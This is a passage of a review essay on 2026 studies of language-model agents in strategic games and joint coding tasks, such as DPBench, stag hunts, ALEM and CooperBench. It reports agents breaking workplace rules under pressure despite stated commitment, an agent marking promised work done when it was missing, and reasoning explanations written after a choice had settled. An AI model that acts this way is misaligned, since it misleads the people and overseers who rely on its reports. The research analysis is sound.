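*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In one of its games, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent that picked each letter with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the earlier moves, and asked for only a letter.

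The researchers measured the model's beliefs about its opponent by asking the model directly and by using a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts the opponent's strategy from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model just before it chooses. They fitted the weights on some games and tested them on others. In four of five tests across three kinds of game, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. A probe shows that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

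Choosing the best action according to the probed belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the two-action games. A game can count towards this figure even if the model usually picks the better action. Suppose one action is worth 8 points and the other 4, and a model picks the better one 95% of the time. Its expected payoff is 7.8 points, and always picking the better action would raise it by 0.2.

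Llama closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and would have closed nearly all the rest if it had acted on the probed belief.

Some of this loss probably has little to do with beliefs. In Sobotka and colleagues' sample prompt, action B dominates A, meaning it has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4). If the payoffs are independent random draws, one action will dominate the other in half of all games. A model that picks the dominated action has misused the payoff table, and knowing more about its opponent would not help. The models also favoured the letter A, even when the researchers swapped the labels.

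Changing the numbers inside a model to push it towards a different belief moved its choices in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probed belief into the prompt changed its choices more but did not reliably raise its payoffs. The loss may be smaller in newer models, since with GPT-5.4 mini it largely disappeared in games with two actions, though it returned in games with three.

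Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b alone in a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid, so its mistakes could not come from hidden information. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was and whether it had the key, and they inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model gives up by not choosing the best action under its own estimated belief:

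gap = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the chosen action).

For example, suppose the model gives an 80% probability to being in a square where moving up is worth 1 point, and 20% to a square where it is worth nothing. Moving left is worth 0.5 in either square. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

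Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. These figures measure lost value, not how often the model ignored its beliefs.

They also depend heavily on the inferred values, which predicted the model's behaviour poorly. Those values correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Inferring values from moves can also hide mistakes. If the model regularly walks the wrong way, the inferred values may favour that direction, and the method would then record no gap.

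Three decisions give more direct evidence, though the researchers selected them because the model had walked into a wall. When they asked it separately, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. An agent could likewise repeat a promise correctly when asked and then not act on it. In that case, the reminder in the invented log would not help, even if B had not lied.

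Another result suggests caution in using an agent's private reasoning to diagnose a broken promise. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice each time. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the final choice later appeared explicitly in the text. The preference had settled before that point in all but about 0.1% of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens. If B explains near the end of its reasoning why it is breaking its promise, it may have made the choice well before it wrote the explanation.

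The reasoning text still affects the model's choice. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability of at least 95%, adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice changed its preferred action 62.5% of the time. A reminder inside the reasoning might therefore work better than one at the top of a long prompt, but this experiment did not test reminders.

### Asking agents whether they will comply

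It would be easier to ask agents beforehand whether they will keep to a rule. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (temperature 0.2) in 5,760 runs. Each run had three steps:

1. The agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. It chose an option in a workplace scenario where at least one option followed the rules. Some versions added pressure, such as an urgent deadline or a manager's demand.
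3. It received a message challenging its choice and then gave a final decision.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment in the first answer from 1 (none) to 5 (absolute), and every run scored 4 or 5. In the standard condition, where the agent also had memories of resisting pressure and a description of itself as careful about rules, the final decisions broke the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM.

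The agents therefore did what they said they would do most of the time, but their answers did not predict when they would not. Because every agent counted as strongly committed, the rate at which agents broke their commitment is the same as the rate at which they broke the rules. Without the description and memories, Gemma broke the rules in 8.8% of runs, about three times as often as with them, but its stated commitment still scored 4 or 5 every time.

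The reported rate of rule-breaking for GLM may be too low, because Kang and colleagues left out the 13 to 20 final decisions in each condition that the judge could not classify. If all of those decisions broke the rules, the rate would be about 9% or 10%.

The question was also very general. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a question about the particular scenario might distinguish better between the agents. "Will you refuse to skip the identity check if your manager tells you to?" gives an agent more chance to reveal an exception than "Do you follow policy under pressure?" Every run included the general question, so the study can't show whether answering it made the agents more likely to comply. Leaving the question out of half the runs would test this.

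## Simultaneous moves and long joint tasks

Agents can do everything they say they will and still fail as a team. If five agents each announce that they will take the fork on their left, and all five do, their message-action consistency is perfect, but none of them can get the second fork they need to eat. This is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s to study programs that compete for shared resources. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns it into a test for language models.

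### Five agents and five forks

Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both forks next to it to eat, and puts them down afterwards. At each step it can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only the two forks next to it. A game lasts up to 30 steps. A *deadlock* occurs when the agents hold all five forks but no agent has two.

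The agents are in identical positions with identical instructions, so copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. Taking the left fork is sensible for any one of them, but if all five do it at once, each holds one fork and waits for another. If they moved in turn, the fifth agent would find one of its forks already gone and could leave the other on the table, which would let a neighbour eat.

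With simultaneous moves and no messages, the results over 20 or 30 games per model were:

| Agents | Games with a deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0.30 |

Every model deadlocked more often than agents that moved at random, although GPT-5.2's difference from random could be due to chance. The models rank differently by number of meals. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about twice as often as GPT-5.2, but its agents ate just as many meals.

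When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, while Claude did so in 60% of games and Grok in 25%. These figures are hard to interpret. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute Claude's deadlocks to agents that kept waiting until time ran out, and their rules count a game as deadlocked if it ends before every agent reaches a target number of meals. By that rule, most of Gemini's games should also have counted as deadlocked, because its groups averaged only 1.7 meals per game between five agents, compared with 2.3 for Claude's groups. The paper is also inconsistent about whether all five agents or only one moves in each turn-taking step. If only one does, each agent had six moves per game instead of 30, and so fewer chances to block the others.

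### Why one round of talk was not enough

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let Gemini 2.5 Flash agents send messages before each simultaneous move. The deadlock rate was 90.0% with no messages, 86.7% with one round, 0.0% with three rounds and 5.0% with five. The last two figures come from only 20 games each, so the true rate with three rounds could be as high as 16%.

Their explanation is that one round doesn't give agents time to settle on different roles. All the agents write at once, so after one round each may know only that everyone plans to take the left fork. In a second round, one agent can offer to wait and the others can plan around it.

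This is plausible, but the published prompts suggest a simpler reason. With three or five rounds, agents received separate discussion prompts before they had to choose an action. With one round, they seem to have received only a prompt that asked for a message and an action in the same reply. If so, their neighbours could not read the message until the next step, when all the forks might already be taken. According to the paper's description, messages arrived before the agents acted, so either the description or the account of the prompts is wrong. Three rounds took four to five times as many model calls as one round, which roughly fits the prompts if three rounds needed four calls per step and one round needed one.

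It is also uncertain whether the messages themselves caused the improvement. Agents that sent no messages deadlocked in only 5.0% of games when their prompt told them to predict what their neighbours would do and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork. As in Yao and colleagues' resource game, talking may have helped partly by giving agents more turns to think.

A fixed rule worked at least as well as talking. When the prompt told even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take their left, there were no deadlocks and the group ate 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.56 after three rounds of talk. But the meals were shared less evenly than in any other condition. Showing agents what happened in the last three or five steps made no clear difference.

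After three rounds of talk, agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each agent followed through independently at that rate, all five would do so in only 26% of steps (0.762⁵). The absence of deadlocks therefore did not depend on every agent following through, since one agent leaving the last fork on the table is enough to avoid a deadlock.

Groups of ten Gemini agents deadlocked in only 10.0% of games, even without messages. If every agent always took its left fork first, group size would not affect the deadlock rate, so the agents were evidently not following one fixed rule. A high deadlock rate with five agents does not reliably predict the rate in larger groups.

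### One move without messages

Sharing a model can help agents coordinate without messages if they need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with games in which each agent moves once, at the same time as the others, with no information about them except that they run the same model.

The baseline is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the first agent earns 3 points and the second earns 2 if both choose A, the reverse if both choose B, and neither earns anything if they choose differently. In one equilibrium, each agent picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They then make the same choice with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, and earn an average of 1.2 points each. Both would earn more if they always chose A.

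Sinishaw and colleagues scored the equilibrium result 0, the best possible joint result 1 and the worst −1. When a game had several equilibria that treat the players alike, they used the one with the lowest joint payoff, so a score slightly above zero is only a modest success.

The tests covered two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In two-player games, both hosted models almost always scored above zero, and Gemini reached the maximum score in five of the seven game types. The open-weight models usually scored above zero when both players did best by making the same choice. But in *anti-coordination* games, where the players gain by choosing differently, several scored below −0.5.

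The researchers suggest that copies reason alike and so tend to pick the same action. They also say that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but this is difficult to reconcile with GPT-5.6 Luna's score of at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. Two agents that follow the same strategy and pick A with probability *p* choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half, so they need some difference between them to do better. The software did query the copies as "Player 1" and "Player 2", and a capable model could have used those labels to assign roles.

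A preference for the first option on the list could also look like coordination. Sinishaw and colleagues changed the order of the options to prevent this but don't report whether both players saw the same order. If both saw the same order, two agents that always picked the first option would still match each time.

The team games had two teams of two or three agents. With two actions available, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below zero in three of the six types of game. Every model scored above zero in games where each team had to reach a target number of contributors. With three actions, most scores were negative. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to coordinate with one copy of itself does not carry over well to teams. This conclusion covers only the small models, because the hosted ones were too expensive to run on the team games.

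### What one word adds in a stag hunt

In a *stag hunt*, players do best if they all make the same risky choice. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player version. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, anyone who hunted the stag earns nothing and anyone who hunted a hare earns 3.

Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other three all join in is above 30%. If each joins independently with probability *q*, then *q*³ must be greater than 0.3, so *q* must be above about 67%. An agent that thinks each partner is fairly likely to join, but below that threshold, should hunt a hare.

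The players were four open-weight models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, groups with one of each never chose the stag. When every agent could broadcast one word before choosing, they chose it 96.7% of the time. In groups with two same-family pairs, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. "Stag" accounted for 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

One word was enough here because the agents only had to reassure one another that they would all make the same choice. Five philosophers who all broadcast "left" can still deadlock, because they need to act differently from one another. How much a team needs to communicate therefore depends partly on whether its members have to match or take different roles.

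Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions. The message prompt told agents to choose a word that would help them coordinate, while the prompt for silent groups did not. A silent group with the same encouragement would show how much the word itself contributed.

Madmoun and Lahlou say that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern, but those models played a different game, in which four players could contribute tokens to a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by four and divided it equally, so each player got back at least as many tokens as they contributed. Cooperating is much easier in this game than in a stag hunt, where a failed attempt to cooperate earns nothing.

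In a version with a smaller multiplier of 1.6, talking raised the open-weight models' contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered their average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Players in this game could pay to punish one another, and Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. An evaluator who measured only cooperation would have concluded that talking helped.

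Messages can also make agents more consistent when they play the same game repeatedly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play four two-player games for ten rounds each. Without messages, agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, and many alternated every round. When each agent could first send one sentence, the switching rate fell to 18.9%. In the stag hunt, it fell by 38.7 percentage points on average, but hardly at all for one of the four models, Falcon 3 7B. Average payoffs also rose in all four games, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

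### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Agents from different developers may have no message channel and no shared habits. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working with such a partner without practicing together first. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using nine small games, including Cat and Dog.

Alice sees a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice moves first and has four options:

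- End the game, which earns the pair 1 point.
- Remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal.
- Turn on a light bulb on Bob's side, which is free.
- Leave the bulb off, which is also free.

If Alice has not ended the game, Bob can then guess the animal or decline to guess. He gets 10 points for a right guess, −10 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for declining.

If both agents know that the light means "cat", they earn 10 points every time. They would do just as well if it meant "dog", and nothing in the rules favours either meaning. Removing the wall is the safe choice, because Bob can then guess correctly and the pair earns −5 + 10 = 5 points. Suppose Alice uses the light and believes that Bob will interpret it as she intends with probability *p*. If Bob guesses, the expected score is

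10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

The expected score is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%. If two meanings are equally plausible, *p* is 50% and the expected score is zero.

The prompt told agents that they would be evaluated with other partners and should choose accordingly, but pairs of different models still averaged well below 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that it had no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then used "on" for the cat to try to get the 10 points. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated the dog as the natural meaning of "on".

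Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on, whichever animal they saw, so the signal gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always did. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned more.

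Agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It acted as if a copy would understand its signal, but used the signal too inconsistently for any partner to interpret.

### Self-play, cross-play and the names of signals

Some agents in the study wrote a program for both roles instead of choosing each move. Hayler and colleagues compared how well a program played with itself (self-play) and with a program written separately (cross-play). The cross-play score for programs *i* and *j* averages both ways of assigning the roles:

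J(*i*, *j*) = ½ [J(*i* as Alice, *j* as Bob) + J(*j* as Alice, *i* as Bob)].

Suppose half the programs use "on" for the cat and half use it for the dog. Each scores 10 with itself. Two programs chosen at random understand each other half the time, so they average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. A program that always removes the wall scores 5 with itself and with any sensible partner. Self-play would rank the less reliable program higher. (These proportions are invented.)

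The real programs also did clearly better in self-play than in cross-play. The gap appeared even when the same model wrote both programs, so using one model throughout a system does not guarantee that its agents will share a convention.

Renaming the signals changed what agents did, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately.

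Agents that wrote programs often paired words by alphabetical order, but this convention can fail. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Some programs also put "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which produced the opposite pairing.

Names can help when they suggest only one answer. In another game with a safe option, the programs independently matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 and scored almost perfectly. When names and payoffs suggested different answers, agents disagreed about which to follow. In a game where one lever had the highest payoff and another was marked with a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the one with the highest payoff.

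Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short set of principles, such as avoiding any signal that could equally well mean the opposite. With these principles in the prompt, agents in Cat and Dog consistently removed the wall. The principles also reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But they made agents too cautious in games that gave them time to establish a convention during play, and they helped programs in only two games.

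In the small games, it is fairly clear where coordination broke down, but this is harder to tell in games that also require planning and memory. LLM-Coordination, an early benchmark from 2023, tried to find the cause of such failures by questioning models at fixed points in a game. Hayler and colleagues say this approach had limited success.

### Separating teamwork from ordinary skill

In ALEM, the survival game by Tessera and colleagues, teams of three agents have up to 10,000 steps to explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Each team has a warrior, a forager and a miner. An agent can attempt another's speciality, but on the hardest setting such attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

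The game separates *base reward*, for ordinary achievements, from *coordination reward*, for achievements that need several agents. For each new game, the software sets how many agents each coordination task needs and whether they must act in the same step, so agents can't memorise these requirements. Each achievement counts once per game, and each score is a percentage of the maximum in its category.

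On the hardest setting, the results included:

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Script that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
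| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 each played ten games at high reasoning settings, relying only on the written rules and their general training. Gemini coordinated as well as the trained agents, which were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error.

The average of about 6% is low, but 100% is not a realistic target. The researchers themselves reached only 22.1% in a single two-hour session of 455 steps. They would probably have scored higher with more time, so 22.1% is not a human limit, though having designed the game gave them an advantage over ordinary players.

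GPT-5.4 was second to Gemini on base reward at every difficulty, but on the hardest setting it earned less than half the coordination reward of Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. This happened even though GPT-5.4's agents traded with one another more than any other model's (48.9 trades per evaluation, compared with 29.3 for Gemini), because trading helps two agents but doesn't get a whole team to the right place at the right time.

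The language models' average total stayed at about 6% on the easy, medium and hard settings, while the trained agents' fell from 21.4% to 15.3%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too little for the extra difficulty to matter. Tasks in which one agent finished what another had started were easier than those that required all agents to act at once. On the strictest simultaneous tasks, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and no other language model earned more than 9%.

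### Removing messages, memory and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the harness in the hardest setting. Each cell below gives the base reward followed by the coordination reward.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 13.8% / 17.5% | 7.3% / 8.8% |
| No messages | 11.6% / 5.3% | 8.3% / 3.8% |
| No scratchpad | 13.6% / 13.1% | 8.6% / 8.6% |
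| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 10.3% / 9.7% | 4.6% / 5.5% |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination reward fell by about 70% and Gemma's by about 57%, while base reward changed much less. This is good evidence that the messages helped agents work together and did not just improve their play in general. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household robots, by contrast, did worse when they could talk. Duplicated work may have helped their silent teams, but it does not help when an ALEM task requires two agents to strike at the same moment.

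A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled the messages by purpose. It classified about 36% of Gemini's messages as coordinating timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. It also classified Gemini's messages more often as proposing shared targets and as telling teammates what to do. The labeling model is from the same family as one of the models it judged, but it did not see which model had written each message.

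Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination reward by about four percentage points but barely affected Gemma's. Gemini mostly wrote plans in its scratchpad, sometimes with an action for each coming step, while Gemma usually wrote a line about its current state. The test removed only part of the agents' memory, because their prompts still contained their last eight observations and actions. An agent may need a longer record to keep a promise it made many steps earlier.

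Less reasoning reduced both kinds of reward for both models. Gemini's messages became shorter and its step-by-step plans almost disappeared, so some of the loss in coordination may have come from poorer communication.

### What mixed teams lose by arithmetic

ALEM's six mixed teams earned an average of 3.3 percentage points less coordination reward than the same models earned in teams made up of copies of one model, but 1.1 points more base reward. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their messages, plans or actions.

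The scoring could produce the same pattern without any such trouble. A base achievement counts for the team if any agent unlocks it, so one strong agent can raise the score for all three. A coordination task needs several capable agents at once. Suppose a model does its part of a two-agent task 60% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. Two copies of the stronger model succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of attempts and two copies of the weaker one in 4%, for an average of 20%. A mixed pair succeeds in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, although nothing about the two models clashes. (These rates are invented.)

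Changing which model had which role also changed the result. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models earned 5.0% of the coordination reward with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% in teams made up of copies of a single model. A fair test of mixed teams would rotate the roles and compare each team's result with the one predicted from its members' individual success rates.

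## Coordination in software and office work

Like human programmers, agents that share a codebase can work separately for hours and find out only at the end whether their pieces fit together. Unlike in some ALEM tasks, they don't have to act at the same moment, but each has to predict what the other's code will look like. Automated tests can check the combined result without a judge.

### Two features in one codebase

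*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 coding tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. Each agent reads only its own feature's description and works on a private copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the hidden tests for both features.

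The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote combined solutions to confirm that the two features in each task are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

One task comes from Jinja, a library that fills templates with data. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a "case_sensitive" option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It defaults to False, so they count as the same city. Agent 2 had to add a "reverse" option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function, so the version-control program Git reports a conflict if the agents edit those lines separately.

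The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words. They agreed that Agent 1 would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and that Agent 2 would add its option after Agent 1's. Agent 2 then put both options into its own copy to avoid a conflict, and reported that "case_sensitive" defaulted to True. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the pair failed.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to write, and that one message about the default value would have prevented the failure. Their own account gives reason to doubt that another message would have helped, because Agent 1 had already stated the correct default and did not object when Agent 2 reported the wrong one.

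The prompt may also explain why the agents talked so much about line numbers. It included instructions to coordinate "line-by-line" and to give exact line ranges, but none to agree on default values or on how the features should behave.

### How much worse the pairs did

In the solo baseline, one agent implements both features. The published counts give these success rates:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
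|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

The paper rounds the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs to 25%. It gives the relative drop from single agents to pairs as 30% in the abstract, around 50% for the leading models in the introduction, and 41% in an appendix. The 41% comes from sorting the tasks into ten difficulty bands and weighting the bands about equally, regardless of how many tasks each contains. Across all five models, single agents had 1,039 successes and pairs had 558, a drop of 46%. None of these methods produces a 30% drop from the published counts.

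Khatua and colleagues also found that pairs lost most, compared with single agents, on tasks of medium difficulty. They rated a task as harder when fewer of the five models solved it alone. This definition partly explains the smaller loss on the hardest tasks, since single agents rarely or never solved them and pairs could hardly do worse.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings another feature, some decline is inevitable because more tests have to pass. If each feature passed independently 83% of the time, which matches the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, so larger teams probably had more trouble coordinating.

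The version of the paper for an October 2026 conference adds two comparisons. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten. The tasks can therefore be done when the work is split, and weak coding does not explain most of the failures.

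### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. For four of the five models, messages significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts, but they didn't significantly raise the success rate of any model.

The way the software merged the code may have hidden some of the benefit. It first tried an ordinary Git merge. If the result didn't pass the tests, it tried a "union" merge, which keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that failed too, a small language model cleaned up what was left. The table shows the share of tasks that passed after the first step and after all three:

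| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All three steps, no messages | All three steps, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

With an ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 percentage points. The union merge removed this advantage because it repaired more of the conflicts from pairs that worked without messages. Messages therefore helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly with conflicts that the merge software could resolve anyway. A team without such software might have gained more from messages.

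Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions per plan sent. Khatua and colleagues point out that questions may be a sign of trouble rather than a cause of it. Similarly, early plans may not be the cause of fewer conflicts, since pairs were not randomly assigned to plan first.

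### Three classes of failure

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks and assigned each a main cause:

- *Expectation* (42%): an agent says clearly what it is doing, but its partner acts as if that work were not happening. In one task, an agent warned its partner not to add a particular data type because both branches would then contain it. The partner added it anyway, with a mistake, and the merged code kept the faulty version.
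- *Commitment* (32%): an agent does not do what it promised. One agent promised to add two options to a piece of code and later marked both as done, but the merged code contained only one.
- *Communication* (26%): an agent fails to share what its partner needs. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 tasks, so the order of the three classes could easily change in another sample. The boundaries between the classes are also loose, since the commitment class includes failures to set up an agreement that the partner could check, which is not the same as breaking a promise.

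The example of a broken promise shows only the merged code, so a reader can't tell whether the agent never wrote the missing option or the merge lost it. An evaluator who tracks promises should compare each promise with both the agent's code before the merge and the final result.

Agents working in private copies could not check a partner's claim to have finished something. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact agreed lines into their messages, or run a joint check before declaring the work safe.

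### Sharing code instead of describing it

The CooperBench project later tested what happens when agents can see each other's code, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. In the first setting, two equal partners could only exchange messages. In the second, they could also fetch each other's code through Git. In the third, one agent led the other. This pair had a shared task list, a scratchpad folder that both could read and write, and a protocol of set commands for sending requests and replies. The lead had to combine both agents' work before submitting it.

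A report on 50 tasks by a contributor to the project, ProKil (2026), in *docs*, and one on the full set, CooperBench (2026), give these success rates:

| Setting | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners, messages only | 26% | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two partners, shared Git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member | 62% | 61% |
| Lead and member, no task list | 40% | not tested |
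| Lead and member, no scratchpad | 30% | not tested |
| Lead and member, no protocol | 70% | 62% |

Pairs that could only send messages did worst. Without the shared folder, the lead-and-member team did hardly any better, even though it still had its roles, task list and messages. Seeing a partner's code seems to have mattered much more than reading about it.

The smaller differences are not reliable. Partners with shared Git beat the single agent on the 50 tasks but lost to it on the full set. In a second set of results for the same 50 tasks, with the same model and agent, the single agent succeeded on 27 and the pairs on 25. Removing the protocol raised the lead-and-member team's success rate by eight percentage points on the 50 tasks but hardly changed it on the full set. The lead-and-member team's advantage over a single agent is better supported because it appears on the full set, but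 it shrinks from about six percentage points to four if the 16 tasks without a team result count as failures.

The team also took longer than the single agent, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds. The lead typically worked for more than two minutes after the member had finished, because it still had to combine and test the code. Pairs with shared Git finished in 3 minutes 26 seconds, but they had no agent responsible for combining the code.

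CooperBench found merge conflicts in 79% of the lead-and-member tasks and 56% of the tasks for partners with shared Git. The lead-and-member setting also had more successes, so ranking the two settings by fewest conflicts would have put them in the wrong order.

The scoring software also made mistakes. ProKil describes an early run in which both agents merged each other's work and submitted identical code. When the software tried to apply the second agent's changes on top of the first's, there was nothing left to change, and it scored both features as failures. Both features passed after a correction, so the original score had made successful coordination look like a failure.

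### Working in turn

Some of these conflicts disappear if the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and a simpler coding agent on 14 tasks whose features overlapped heavily. Agents that took turns passed five tasks, the same number as a single agent, while teams that split the work and ran in parallel passed two.

When agents took turns, the most common failure was that the second agent's feature worked but the first agent's did not. The project therefore had each agent write a small test for its own feature, and the next agent had to keep that test passing. This raised the number of successes from five to eight.

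The gain did not carry over to other tasks. The tests lowered successes from nine to eight on a second set of 14 tasks and from five to four on a mixed set of ten. Across all three sets, the total rose only from 19 to 20 out of 38. The developers had designed the tests after studying failures on the first set, so good results on that set are unsurprising.

The second agent probably wasn't breaking the first one's work, either. In a separate check of 28 tasks, including the first 14, a single agent also failed every feature that a team working in turn failed, including those that had seemed to break. The new tests may have helped by making the first agent check its own work. Giving the single agent the same instruction would show whether the gain had anything to do with teamwork.

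### Larger projects with a lead

A single agent can easily keep track of two small features, so a partner adds little. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) uses larger tasks. Its benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks in which agents get a working program and its documentation but not its code. The agents have to work out what the program does by running it, then write their own version. Hidden tests compare the behavior of the original program and the agents' version.

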